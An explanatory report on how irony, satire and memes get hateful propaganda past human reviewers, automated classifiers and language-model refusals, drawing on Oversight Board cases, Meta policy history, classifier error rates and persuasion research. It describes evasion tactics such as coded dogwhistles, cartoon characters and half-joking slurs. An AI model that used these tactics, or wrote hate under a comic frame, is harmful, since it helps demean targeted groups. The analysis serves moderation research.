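# Humor and irony as a way past AI content safeguards

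## What are irony, satire and memes, and which safeguards do they meet?

Ironic propaganda spreads a political or hateful message in the form of a joke, such as a cartoon, a mock advertisement, a captioned photograph or a sarcastic post. The joking form makes it hard for a content safeguard to judge. A safeguard is any check on content: a human reviewer, a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories, such as hateful or not hateful), or a language model's own refusal to write what a user asks for. Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar (2023), in *Humour as an online safety issue*, warn that social media platforms may remove critical or harmless humor, and may also fail to act on humor that sows division and hate. Both errors arise because a joke often means something other than its literal words, so its meaning has to be inferred.

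### The kinds of humor

Humor, in the broadest sense, is anything a person says or makes in order to amuse. The dominant explanation of why it amuses is the incongruity theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, the theory holds that we laugh when something violates our usual mental patterns and expectations. We must also enjoy the violation, since it could instead frighten or disgust us. One of the encyclopedia's examples is Mae West's line "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution." The listener takes "institution" in one sense, then hears it used in another and has to reinterpret the line.

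Irony is saying something while signalling that the literal words are not what the speaker means. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, imagine two friends eating a disappointing lunch at a restaurant that a third friend, Diana, had recommended. One says to the other, "The food is really succulent!" He has tasted it too, so she is not giving him information. On the "echoic" account of irony, she repeats someone else's thought, here Diana's praise, to show him what she thinks of it. On the rival "pretence" account, she pretends to be someone who would say this sincerely. Both accounts agree that irony expresses a dismissive attitude, which the speaker leaves unspoken and the listener has to infer. Unlike a liar, an ironist normally hopes the listener will notice that the statement is false.

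Satire is humor that criticizes a person, institution or practice, often through irony or exaggeration. A spoof notice in which a government office introduces a new form for requesting fewer forms is satire of bureaucracy. Parody is humorous imitation of a person, work or style, such as "Jack and Jill" rewritten as a workplace accident report. A piece can be both, but a parody need not criticize anything. Platforms' rules often make exceptions for satire and parody. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues compared the policies of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok in 2021 and again in 2022, and found that all four gave satire and parody special protection but none properly defined either, so moderators who applied the exception relied mostly on their own idea of what satire is.

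The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation. On the internet it means an image, clip or phrase that many people copy and alter, usually with a short caption. For example, somebody posts a photograph of a cat slumped over a keyboard with the caption "Monday", and other people repost it with new captions. Shifman (2013), in *Memes in a Digital World*, defines a meme as the whole group of such items, whose makers know of the others. She separates three things that people can copy or change, which are content (the idea), form (the picture and layout) and stance (the maker's position towards the message and its audience). A user can keep the cat and the layout but change the stance from affection to contempt, and a viewer who sees only that copy may have no way of noticing the change.

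Disparagement humor belittles a person or social group. *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians* adopts Ferguson and Ford's wider definition, which also counts ideologies and possessions as possible targets. A football fan who jokes that a rival club rents out its trophy cabinet as storage space is using disparagement humor, but moderators have no good reason to object. Comedians distinguish punching up, which is joking about people with more power than the speaker, from punching down, which is joking about people with less. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues argue that lawful jokes which punch down on historically marginalized groups can cause cumulative harm, whatever the speaker intended. If they are right, a safeguard does not always need to infer intent, but it still has to identify whom the joke belittles, which can be difficult.

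### One sentence, three readings

Suppose a river runs through a town, and someone posts on the local forum: "Wall off Eastbank and our bicycles will be safe at last."

The words fit three readings. A resident who already dislikes people from Eastbank reads the wall as exaggeration and the rest as true. To this resident, Eastbankers really are thieves and someone has finally dared to joke about it, so he may laugh at them. A critic of that prejudice reads the sentence as an echo of the town's bigots, meant to make them look silly, and may laugh at the bigots. A newcomer who has never heard of the quarrel takes the words literally and believes that Eastbank has a problem with bicycle theft and that somebody is proposing a wall.

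Real audiences divide in roughly this way. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, showed 332 American students a three-minute clip from *The Colbert Report*, a television show in which comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit with a straight face. In the clip, Colbert told a left-wing radio host that conservatives were right and liberals were wrong. The more conservative students were, the more likely they were to say that Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what he said. Liberal students tended to say he was using satire. Conservative and liberal students found him about equally funny.

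The audience did not split cleanly by political ideology, which explained about 6% of the variation in the answers after the researchers controlled for sex, party, previous viewing and other background. The finding on funniness is less certain, because the researchers calculated that the study had only a 40% chance of detecting a small effect. But about 95% of the students watched the show at least sometimes, so unfamiliarity with the act is unlikely to explain the result. LaMarre and colleagues also cite a 1974 study by Vidmar and Rokeach of the comedy *All in the Family*, whose lead character, Archie Bunker, was a parody of a bigot. That study found that viewers who shared his politics thought he was making legitimate points.

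### Poe's law

Poe's law is the claim that without a clear signal of the author's intent, readers cannot tell a parody of an extreme view from the view itself. It comes from a remark Nathan Poe made in 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian internet forum. Poe said that without a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humor, some reader would mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. Internet users have since extended the remark to extreme views in general. Parody works largely by exaggeration, and an extreme view leaves little room for that, because somebody probably holds the exaggerated version in earnest.

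Poe's original claim is easier to defend because it required only that some reader would be fooled. Most people who read Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) today understand that Swift did not want poor Irish families to sell their infants as food, although the narrator recommends this in the tone of a sober economist. But they have usually heard of Swift, and often a teacher has warned them that the essay is satire. Bricker and Godioli (2025), in *Humour and conflict in the digital age*, include the essay in a long line of satires that clashed with the standards of their own time. They argue that the internet has made such clashes more common because jokes now travel far from their original setting. A post that was plainly ironic among friends can reach readers who lack the context to recognize the irony.

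Under Poe's law, readers can mistake parody for sincerity or sincerity for parody. Signals of intent help readers tell them apart. LaMarre and colleagues contrast Colbert, who rarely broke character, with Jon Stewart of *The Daily Show*, who showed viewers what he actually thought by stepping out of character and laughing at himself. Writers can use smileys or tone tags such as "/j" for "joking", but a committed extremist can add these as easily as a satirist can. Some groups deliberately cultivate deniability, the ability to claim, when challenged, that a message was never serious.

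### Three points of control

A safeguard can act when someone asks a model to write the content, when a platform scans it automatically, and when a human reviews a report about it. At each point, some of the evidence that people ordinarily use to recognize irony is missing. Much of that evidence lies outside the words, such as who the speaker is and what was said earlier. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review experiments in which readers judged the same statement to be more sarcastic when the speaker had an occupation they associated with irony, such as comedian. In another experiment, a speaker who had found her way said "We are definitely lost!", and readers more often took this as ironic if someone earlier in the story had worried aloud about getting lost.

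**The request.** A language model works from the user's request, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the company that runs the application. Suppose a user asks for ten slogans in the voice of a man who wants to wall off Eastbank. The user may mention a comedy night, but the model usually cannot verify that. It has no information about who will post or read the slogans, and no audience reaction to draw on because they have not been written yet. Of the three points, this is the only one where a safeguard can prevent the material from being written. Its false alarms are also the least visible, since a refusal leaves no deleted post for outsiders to count.

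In an **automatic scan**, a classifier receives the post itself, as text, image or both, and typically returns a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the platform removes the post, limits its spread or passes it to a person. The great advantage of scanning is that it can reach every post, including those that nobody complains about. But the classifier often has no access to the author's earlier posts, the group in which the joke appeared or the history of the meme, and that history can completely change the meaning. On Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, users have long used Winnie the Pooh as mocking code for President Xi Jinping, and Bricker and Godioli describe the bans that followed. Someone who doesn't know the code sees only a cartoon bear, and a rule that blocks the bear blocks children's stories as well as political satire. Classifiers also err on jokes even when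 they have the context.

In **human review**, a reviewer opens a post after a user has reported it or a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers may be able to look at the account and the replies, and their general knowledge of people helps them recognize irony. But they may not know the language, country or subculture the joke came from, and they have little time for each case. They also depend on somebody objecting. If the insiders on the Eastbank forum all enjoy the joke, none of them has a reason to report it.

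Meta, the largest social media company, is shifting content review from people to AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relayed the company's statement that AI already did half of its content review. The News International, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) that the goal was more than 90% for certain content formats by the end of the year. By November, Meta employees were telling the *Guardian* that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts they should have left alone, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees gave no error rate. Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.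 Both accounts can be true, because an average over all violating content can improve while the handling of jokes gets worse.

### Counting the errors

Comparing safeguards requires counting two kinds of mistake. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful post the safeguard lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless post it blocks or flags.

Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 posts are ironic hate. A classifier catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000 posts. It therefore flags 26,800 posts, of which 7,000 are hateful.

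| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Harmful posts that get through | 3,000 |
| False alarms | Harmless posts that the classifier flags | 19,800 |
| Recall | Share of all harmful posts that the classifier catches | 7,000 / 10,000 = 70% |
| Precision | Share of all flags that are right | 7,000 / 26,800 ≈ 26% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | ≈ 0.38 |

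Nearly three quarters of the flags are wrong, despite a false-alarm rate of only 2%, because the base rate (the share of all posts that are hateful) is low. Harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by 99 to 1, so 2% of the harmless posts is almost three times as many as 70% of the hateful ones. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since the classifier labels 97.7% of all posts correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would label 99% correctly.

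The base rate also affects published results, so an F1 score means little to a reader who does not know what share of the test set is hateful. Researchers often test classifiers on collections in which that share is far higher than on a real platform. On a test set of 500 hateful and 500 harmless posts, the same classifier catches 350 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 10 of the harmless ones. Its precision rises to 97% and its F1 to 0.81, although the classifier has not changed.

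AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is another measure of a classifier's performance. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Because it does not depend on the mix of harmful and harmless posts, AUROC is convenient for comparing two classifiers but is a poor forecast of how either will perform on a platform. A classifier with the error rates above would ordinarily have an AUROC of at least 0.84, but three in four of its flags would still be wrong.

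Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and recall to 40%. False alarms fall from 19,800 to 4,950, but misses rise from 3,000 to 6,000. Which setting is better depends on how much damage a missed post does, how much wrongly removing a joke matters, and what happens after a flag. If the platform deletes everything flagged at the original setting, it deletes 19,800 harmless posts. If it sends the flags to reviewers instead, they must read those 19,800 posts along with the 7,000 hateful ones, and they will see the 3,000 hateful posts that the classifier missed only if users complain.

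## How does an ironic frame get hateful messages past human reviewers?

Suppose Eastbank, the district in the joke about bicycle theft, is home mostly to one ethnic minority. Somebody reports the post, which reads, "Wall off Eastbank and our bicycles will be safe at last." The platform's rules forbid calling an ethnic group criminals, but the post mentions neither the group nor theft, and leaves readers to infer that the residents are thieves. The reviewer has a long queue, sees no accusation in the words and closes the report. If anyone challenges the author, he can say he was making fun of people who want walls.

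### How the joke protects the message

The insult in the Eastbank post is implied. Young (2025), in *Dogwhistles, Discrimination, Humour and the Law*, calls such remarks dogwhistles, which look harmless but carry a derogatory message for part of the audience. Young borrows the philosopher Jennifer Saul's distinction between an "overt code" and a "covert effect". An overt code is a signal that insiders recognize and outsiders miss, as when users wrote the brand names "Google" and "Skittle" in place of slurs. A covert effect works on people who would reject the same idea if someone stated it openly. The American phrase "welfare queen", for example, evokes a racial stereotype without mentioning race. Reviewers are vulnerable to both because they may not know the code and may absorb the suggestion like anyone else.

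Young recounts a Croatian case in which reviewers repeatedly missed an implied message. In December 2021, a news portal's Facebook page carried an altered cartoon of the Pied Piper. The piper came from a village associated with an anti-Serb song, and the rats he led out of the city of Knin stood for ethnic Serbs. The rats left on a tractor, a reference to a military operation in which Serb civilians disappeared or were killed. Users complained 397 times. About forty moderators reviewed the video and found no hate speech, although people commenting under it had understood the references. The moderators spoke Croatian, so a shortage of people who knew the language can't explain the result. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, concluded that they had misread the policy as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats.

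A joke also lets its author deny a hateful meaning. Jean-Marie Le Pen, honorary president of France's Front National, joked in a speech about what Roma people do "naturally", using the verb *voler*, which means both "to fly" and "to steal". French courts fined him for insulting an ethnic group. On appeal he argued that he might only have meant that Roma tend to move around. The pun is hardly funny on that reading, but the verb's double meaning makes it possible, and anyone who accuses the speaker has to show that he meant "to steal".

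Anyone who objects has to explain the joke and risks looking humorless. Young points out that the speaker can then claim to be the victim of a misunderstanding, or of an audience that cannot take a joke. Costa (2025), in *Meme Work in Anti-Veg\*nism Humor on Instagram*, calls this protection "discursive immunity". Costa examined 28 memes from a Brazilian account that mocks vegans, many of which portray vegan men as weak and emotionally fragile. A vegan man who complains about such a meme seems to confirm the stereotype. The sample is far too small to show how often the tactic silences people.

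Finally, reviewers have to apply written rules, and coded jokes often fall outside them. Young describes a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colors of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Users reported it twelve times. Meta's reviewers checked it only against the rule on suicide and self-injury and twice left it up, even though the user who posted it called himself a transphobe in his profile.

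Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers attacks on ethnic, religious and other protected groups, allows people to repeat hateful speech to condemn it if their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. This favors careful propagandists over satirists, because satirists often quote forbidden words and must make their intention clear, while propagandists who avoid those words can benefit from ambiguity without having to explain themselves.

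### Strategic mainstreaming

Schmid, Schulze and Drexel use the term "strategic mainstreaming" in *Unmasking the Dark Side of Humour* for deliberate efforts by extremist groups to make their ideology acceptable to a wider public. These groups usually use indirect, mild or humorous messages that gradually shift what people regard as normal. A far-right channel might add a caption about immigrants to a popular film meme with no political history, so that viewers see the idea in a picture they already like.

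In 2017 HuffPost reported on a style guide for contributors to *The Daily Stormer*, a white supremacist website. According to Young, the guide told writers that racial slurs should "come across as half-joking". It said that curiosity or naughty humor would draw readers in, and that repetition of the same points would then persuade them.

Fielitz and Ahmed made a broader argument in *It's Not Funny Anymore* (2021), a paper for the European Commission's Radicalisation Awareness Network. As Young summarizes it, the far right uses humor to lower people's resistance to discriminatory and violent content, and has learned that a successful movement should be entertaining and let people join in. Costa cites the same paper's warning that humor has become a recruitment tool. Memes suit this purpose well because anyone can make a new version, and adding a caption may appeal to people who would never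 write a pamphlet.

To see what extremists actually post and what people look at, Schmid and colleagues analyzed 1,200 memes posted in 2020 and 2021 on German-language far-right channels on Telegram, a messaging app with little moderation. They recorded whether each meme contained humor, what kind it was, and the meme's political content, which ranged from far-right narratives such as xenophobia, hate speech and conspiracy theories to milder themes such as hostility to elites and praise for the in-group. They then compared the memes' view counts.

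Humor and milder content were more common than explicit far-right content, as strategic mainstreaming predicts. Explicit and extreme content also tended to get fewer views. Aggressive humor and parody or satire were the most common kinds of humor, but on their own they were associated with fewer views. Memes that combined explicit far-right narratives with humor got significantly more views than memes with only one of the two.

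Schmid and colleagues regard the last result as evidence that a joke makes extreme ideology more palatable. The result fits less well with the idea that extremists gain by toning down their message, because the message in these successful memes was explicit. The view counts also come from far-right channels, so a high count may mean that a meme reached the general public, as the researchers assume, or that committed followers enjoyed it and shared it among themselves. Because Telegram removes so little, these memes had hardly any reviewers to get past. The study is good evidence that the German far right used humor heavily, but weaker evidence that humor spread its ideas to outsiders, and weaker still that it changed their minds.

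### Do people notice the hate under the humor?

In *Humorous hate speech on social media*, Schmid (2023) examined whether humor hides hostility by checking whether people notice hostility more slowly in a joke or miss it entirely.

In the first of two studies, Schmid interviewed 41 social media users in Germany, aged 16 to 67 and all white. Each person looked at seven memes and said aloud whatever came to mind, while Schmid watched for smiles and frowns. The memes came from Facebook, Reddit and 9Gag, and a separate group of 79 people had rated them as both funny and hateful. The memes' targets included people of color, women, overweight people and unemployed people.

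Many participants reacted to the picture before they took in the words. One 18-year-old called a meme "Very cool!" and then admitted that he hadn't read the text. A 34-year-old woman laughed when she recognized the line about life and a box of chocolates from *Forrest Gump*. She was still smirking as she read the punchline about fat people, and only afterwards frowned and called it lousy. Schmid concluded that a familiar template often amuses people first, and that they notice the hostility afterwards, if at all.

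Younger participants, who knew the meme templates, understood the jokes but were also more willing to tolerate them. A 21-year-old man described a process of desensitization and insisted that "true memers" have nothing to do with hate speech. People unfamiliar with memes were often confused, and a few liked memes they did not understand because the cartoon style made them assume the memes were funny. Participants disapproved of most of the memes they saw, but they judged those about people of color and refugees most harshly and were more lenient towards those about groups they had mixed feelings about.

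In the second study, Schmid showed 65 white students at a German university 48 memes about women or gender. Sixteen were hateful and humorous, sixteen were hateful without humor, and sixteen were humorous without hate. The students pressed a key to classify each meme as hostile or not hostile. They classified 84.1% of the plain hateful memes as hostile but only 67.3% of the humorous hateful ones, so they let through roughly twice as many hateful memes when the memes were humorous.

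Students were predicted to take longer over humorous hate than plain hate, but the difference was not statistically significant (an average of 6.86 seconds against 6.50). Harmless jokes took longest, at 7.06 seconds, perhaps because participants kept searching for something hostile in them. The interviews suggest that people see the joke first and the hate later, but the timings do not confirm it, so giving moderators a few more seconds per post may not fix the problem.

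Schmid also measured "cavalier humor beliefs", the view that jokes are just jokes and shouldn't be taken seriously. Students who held these beliefs more strongly classified fewer memes as hostile, with a correlation of about −0.55. But the correlation was practically the same for hateful memes that contained no joke, so people with this attitude seem to have a higher threshold for hostility in general rather than being misled by humor in particular.

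These results may apply only partly to professional reviewers. Participants had to look for hostility and answer yes or no in about seven seconds, which is closer to reviewers' work than to ordinary scrolling. But the students gave their personal opinion, without a reviewer's training or rulebook. Schmid also matched the two sets of hateful memes for how explicit the hate was, but did not show the same insult with and without a joke, so some of the gap may come from the insults themselves. The safest conclusion is that educated young people who are looking for sexism still overlook more of it when it is funny.

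### A Holocaust-denial meme survives six reports

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) examines a picture of Squidward, a character from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, that an Instagram user with about 10,000 followers posted in September 2020. A speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust" contained standard claims of Holocaust deniers, including that six million Jews could not have died and that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war.

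Users reported the post six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports, either classifying the post as acceptable or closing the report under a policy Meta introduced to reduce reviewers' workload during the pandemic. Human reviewers examined the post twice, in October 2020 and May 2023, and left it up both times. The user who reported it in May 2023 appealed, but Meta automatically closed the appeal under the pandemic policy, which was still in force more than three years after it began. Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case.

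It is unclear whether the cartoon fooled the two reviewers. Meta did not explicitly ban Holocaust denial until October 12, 2020, five days after the first human review, and told the Board that before then it would not have removed a post for denial alone. The first review may therefore have reflected the policy as Meta understood it. The Board disagreed with Meta's understanding, because an existing rule forbade mocking the victims of hate crimes. The second review was a mistake, as Meta accepts, but the reason for it is unknown because Meta doesn't require reviewers to record why they leave a post up.

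There is better evidence that deniers choose cartoons deliberately. An assessment of Holocaust denial on Meta's platforms, commissioned by the Oversight Board, found Squidward in several other antisemitic memes. The researchers reported that people often use children's cartoon characters to get around moderation and reach younger audiences. Others replaced vowels with symbols or hinted at denial without stating it. Posts with blatant terms such as "Holohoax" had become much rarer since October 2020. Meta's ban may have reduced open denial without removing disguised denial.

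When invited by the Board to comment, the author claimed to be an "LGBT comedian" parodying the beliefs of the alt-right. Poe's law makes this defense hard to dismiss, but the Board rejected it for reasons that a careful reviewer could have found. The meme repeated deniers' usual claims in their usual style, without exaggeration. Its hashtags didn't suggest satire and seemed designed to attract viewers. Most damaging, the author had responded to other users' criticism by saying the post was "real history", when a parodist who had fooled people might be expected to explain the joke.

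### A joke about genocide denial disappears

On December 24, 2020, an American Facebook user posted a version of the "two buttons" meme, in which a sweating cartoon figure cannot decide which of two red buttons to press. The user had replaced the figure's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." The joke is that the two claims contradict each other, because the second justifies the genocide that the first denies.

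According to the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* (2021), a user in Sri Lanka reported the comment, and two moderators reviewed it. One found that it broke the hate speech policy, and the other found that it broke the policy on cruel and insensitive content. Facebook, as Meta was then called, removed it under the second policy. After the user appealed, the company decided that the hate speech policy was the right one, but did not tell the user.

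Facebook objected to the button that called Armenians terrorists, which it treated as an attack on an ethnic group. It decided that the exception for people who repeat hate speech to condemn it did not apply, arguing that the sweating figure could be either condemning the two statements or embracing them.

A majority of the Board disagreed and ordered Facebook to restore the comment. The majority said reviewers should judge a meme as a whole. This format normally exposes a contradiction without endorsing either option. The flag showed whose contradiction it was, the Turkish government's position on the genocide was well known, and the user had added a "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically. The majority saw no sense in removing the comment to protect Armenians, because the comment took their side.

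A minority thought the intent was still unclear. They accepted that satire is ambiguous, but held that its target should be clear and that authors should make their intent explicit when the satire is not obvious. The majority answered that satire loses some of its effect if authors have to say they are joking.

The majority has the better argument on this meme, because the joke barely works if the author means both statements sincerely. But the minority identified a real problem. A reviewer has to know the meme format and something about Turkish politics to see the contradiction, and a reader who knows neither sees only a slur against Armenians. The Board therefore recommended that Facebook give moderators enough time, access to its local teams, and a reason to escalate cases when they are unsure whether a meme is satire.

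### Meta's satire exception

Facebook's early moderation rules were lenient toward jokes. In February 2012, the website Gawker published a manual for Facebook's outsourced moderators that a disgruntled freelancer had leaked. Social Media Collective's *The dirty job of keeping Facebook clean* (2012) identifies it as "Abuse Standards 6.1". *'Humour overrules hate speech'* (O'Brien, 2014) quotes its title as an instruction from the manual's page on hate content. Raw Story's *Low-wage Facebook contractor leaks secret censorship list* reports that the manual also banned racial jokes where "the humor is not evident". Under these two rules, a hateful post was less likely to be removed the more obviously it was a joke.

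O'Brien argues that the administrators of hate pages used the leaked manual as a cheat sheet. His example is a joke about running over a Muslim pedestrian, which had been on Facebook for almost two years. He infers the cause from what stayed up, so the example does not prove that moderators were applying the humor rule. But Facebook's public policy was similar. An old version, still in Meta's change log, included the sentence "We allow humor and social commentary related to these topics."

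Facebook withdrew the exception for humor in response to a civil rights audit of July 2020. It told the Oversight Board that it could not define what people find funny in a way that worked at its scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire, which it defined as using irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity to expose or criticize people, behavior or opinions, particularly on political, religious or social issues. This exception appeared in the audit report but not in the Community Standards, the rules that users are expected to follow.

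The confusion became public in March 2021, when the Board took up the "two buttons" case. Facebook said in *Oversight Board Selects Case on a Comment Related to the Armenian People* (2021) that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". But it had a satire exception at the time, and a majority of the Board later found that the meme could qualify for it. After losing the case, Facebook promised to add satire to the Community Standards, NDTV reported.

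The Board had also asked Facebook to let users explain, when they appeal, that a post is satirical. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) dates this feature to August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram. In February 2024, users of the two platforms submitted more than 7.3 million appeals. An explanation can help a reviewer who has not understood a joke, but the poster of the Squidward meme could also have typed "LGBT comedian" as an explanation.

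As of late 2026, Meta's hateful conduct policy allows satirical content that would otherwise break the rules, but only if the author is satirizing the offending elements, or attributing them to someone else, in order to mock or criticize them. The "two buttons" meme qualifies because it attributes both slogans to the Turkish government, while the Squidward meme does not, because it mocks nobody who believes its claims. The policy sensibly has reviewers consider the target of the joke rather than whether it is funny. But Meta lists this exception under rules it enforces only with additional information or context, and a reviewer who sees only the post may have neither.

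Reviewers do not always apply a written exception. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) describes an Instagram post that mocked Elon Musk by showing him reply "Looking into this.…" to a fake thread of outrageous claims, such as that Hitler did not hate Jews. Meta removed the post under its policy on dangerous organizations and individuals, even though that policy contains the same satire exception in nearly the same words.

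The exception also matters only for posts that would otherwise break a rule, and Meta has shortened the list of things that do. An earlier version of the policy named comparisons of women to household objects as a form of dehumanizing speech, but the current version does not. A meme that compares women to dishwashers may therefore be allowed even if it isn't a joke, unless a reviewer finds that it breaks another part of the policy, such as the ban on insults about worthlessness.

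### How courts judge discriminatory jokes

Judges have advantages that reviewers lack, including evidence about the speaker, arguments from both sides and plenty of time. Young examined how British and European courts use these advantages, and found that judges can read irony well but often set a high threshold for punishing it.

The clearest British example is a defamation case, *McAlpine v Bercow*. After an allegation of child abuse against an unnamed senior politician, people on Twitter wrongly speculated that he was Lord McAlpine. Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons, tweeted to ask why McAlpine was trending and added "innocent face". She maintained that the question was neutral. The judge considered what readers would have known from the news, found the "innocent face" insincere and ironic, and held the tweet defamatory. A reader who had missed the news would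 have seen nothing wrong with it.

British judges have been more cautious about coded prejudice. In *Miller v Turner*, the judge recognized a "discernible signal" in a defendant's casual use of antisemitic tropes. She accepted that harassment by dogwhistle could be unlawful in principle, but dismissed the claim because she found too little of it in the facts. In *Erlam v Rahman*, the judge concluded that the supposed racist code existed only in the mind of the person who alleged it. Neither case involved humor, but Young argues that the same reasoning would apply to racist jokes. Claiming to have been joking does not always work as a defense. After the 2024 riots in Britain, a man who told interviewers that his posts were "dark humour" was sentenced for stirring up racial hatred.

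The European Court of Human Rights rejected Le Pen's complaint about his conviction, finding that his pun went beyond humor and was meant to stigmatize Roma. In *M'Bala M'Bala v. France*, which concerned a comedian who had brought a Holocaust denier on stage, it held that hate speech disguised as humor can be as dangerous as a direct attack. But in *Telo de Abreu v. Portugal*, it sided with a councillor whom Portuguese courts had fined for publishing cartoons of a female politician as a bare-breasted pig in stockings. The Court called the stereotypes regrettable, but considered the cartoons political satire and warned that criminal penalties could deter other satirists. Young thinks the Court gave too little weight to the possibility that such cartoons could deter women from entering politics.

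Overall, Young criticizes legal tests for depending heavily on the speaker's intent, which implied messages and jokes both conceal. The criticism is fair, but Young discusses only a few cases, chosen to illustrate different approaches. These cases show that judges disagree about where the line lies, but they can't show how often judges get it wrong.

### Would stricter rules suppress legitimate jokes?

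Platforms could stop giving jokes the benefit of the doubt and remove any that repeat a hateful claim unless the author clearly disowns it. Young wants stronger action against coded hate but warns that laws against implied speech could suppress legitimate expression and stifle creativity. The digital rights group EFF raised a related concern about platforms when the leaked manual appeared in 2012, long before Meta published its satire exception. It warned that inexperienced, underpaid moderators could easily mistake commentary for promotion.

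CEDEM's *Satire on Facebook* (2023) describes how Facebook removed Ukrainians' posts mocking Russia's leadership and its invading army, citing rules against hate speech and violence. Some of the jokes wished death on "executioners", so a reviewer who applied the rules literally would have had grounds to remove them. The Forward's *Meta is failing to catch memes and innuendo promoting Holocaust denial* notes that Meta has also accidentally removed posts that criticized hate speech or taught people about the Holocaust. A stricter rule would predictably remove posts like these, because satirists and teachers usually have to show the prejudice they are attacking.

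Stricter wording would also do little about the most carefully coded messages, because a tougher penalty for comparing Serbs to rats has no effect if reviewers don't see the comparison. An instruction that implied comparisons count would have helped in the Croatian case, and the Oversight Board's ruling, as Young reports it, supplied one. But reviewers who look for hidden meanings will sometimes find meanings that nobody put there, as the accuser did in *Erlam*.

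The Board's other proposals are meant to improve reviewers' judgment without changing the threshold. More time and local advice would help reviewers recognize both coded insults and unfamiliar satire, but they cost money, and Schmid's timings give no reason to think a few extra seconds would help much. It is also hard to tell whether any such reform works. When the Oversight Board asked how accurately Meta enforced its ban on Holocaust denial, the company had no data; its reviewers labeled such posts only as "hate speech". The Board asked Meta to keep more detailed records, including of posts it had removed by mistake.

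## Does humor make propaganda more persuasive?

Humor could help a propagandist in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the Eastbank joke spreads beyond the town forum. More people may notice it and pass it on because it is funny. Some may come to think worse of Eastbankers. Others may keep the opinion they had but feel freer to voice it, or to tolerate a neighbor who does. A few may take the joke literally and believe that somebody is planning a wall.

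Humor is good at attracting attention, at least in advertising, but its average effect on attitudes is small. Experiments on whether humor makes people more tolerant of prejudice have had conflicting results. Some people believe claims that began as satire, but it is hard to show that the satire convinced them.

### Attention and sharing

In a meta-analysis cited by Skalski et al. (2009), Eisend pooled many earlier studies and found that humor in advertising significantly increased attention and positive feelings. An older review they cite concluded that humorous messages almost always attract attention and generally do not harm comprehension. Researchers writing for Social Science Space advised campaigners to consider humor because it can get a campaign shared more widely. These findings come from advertisements and public campaigns, which rarely insult anyone, whereas a hateful joke might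 attract people's attention but also repel them.

In *Subtle Cues, Major Shifts*, Schmid, Greipl and Rieger (2026) tracked the eye movements of 141 mostly young social media users in Germany as they looked at posts containing explicit hostility, derogatory humor or "fear speech", which portrays a group as a threat. Derogatory humor and fear speech attracted at least as much attention as explicit hostility, and participants found them more acceptable, though they thought fear speech was more likely to incite violence. This is good evidence that a joke can get a hostile message seen without provoking as much disapproval, but it doesn't show that anyone thought worse of the targets afterwards.

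View counts, such as those for the far-right memes on Telegram, are even weaker evidence of persuasion. A viewer may have already agreed with a meme, laughed at its author or scrolled past it, and people who share it to condemn it also raise the count. To find out whether a meme changed minds, researchers need to know what its viewers thought before they saw it, or what similar people who never saw it think.

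### Attitude change

The broadest evidence on persuasion comes from *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 89 studies from several fields. It reports the effect of humor as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if humor makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines the outcome. The last column below converts *r* into the chance that a random person who received the humorous message scores higher than a random person who did not, assuming two groups of equal size and scores that follow a bell curve. If humor had no effect, this chance would be 50%.

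| Outcome | *r* | Chance of a higher score with humor |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.13 | 57% |
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 63% |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | 57% |
| Intended behavior | 0.09 | 55% |

Effects of this size are normal in persuasion research, where most choices about how to word a message make little difference. They could still matter to a propagandist who reaches millions of people, but they don't support the idea that jokes are a powerful way to change minds.

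The effect also varies around this average. Walter and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humor up to a point and then fell. They also found that humor related to the message worked better on people who were highly involved in the topic. The humor in hateful memes is usually related to the message, since the insult is the punchline, but people who are highly involved in a political quarrel have often already taken a side.

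*How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022), a meta-analysis covering 22,969 participants, found that people learned more from satirical news than from a message with no relevant information, but no more than from regular news with similar content. The jokes therefore added no measurable learning. The evidence that satire persuaded people was also limited. Its persuasive effects were stronger in student samples than in the general population, so experiments on campuses may exaggerate its effects elsewhere.

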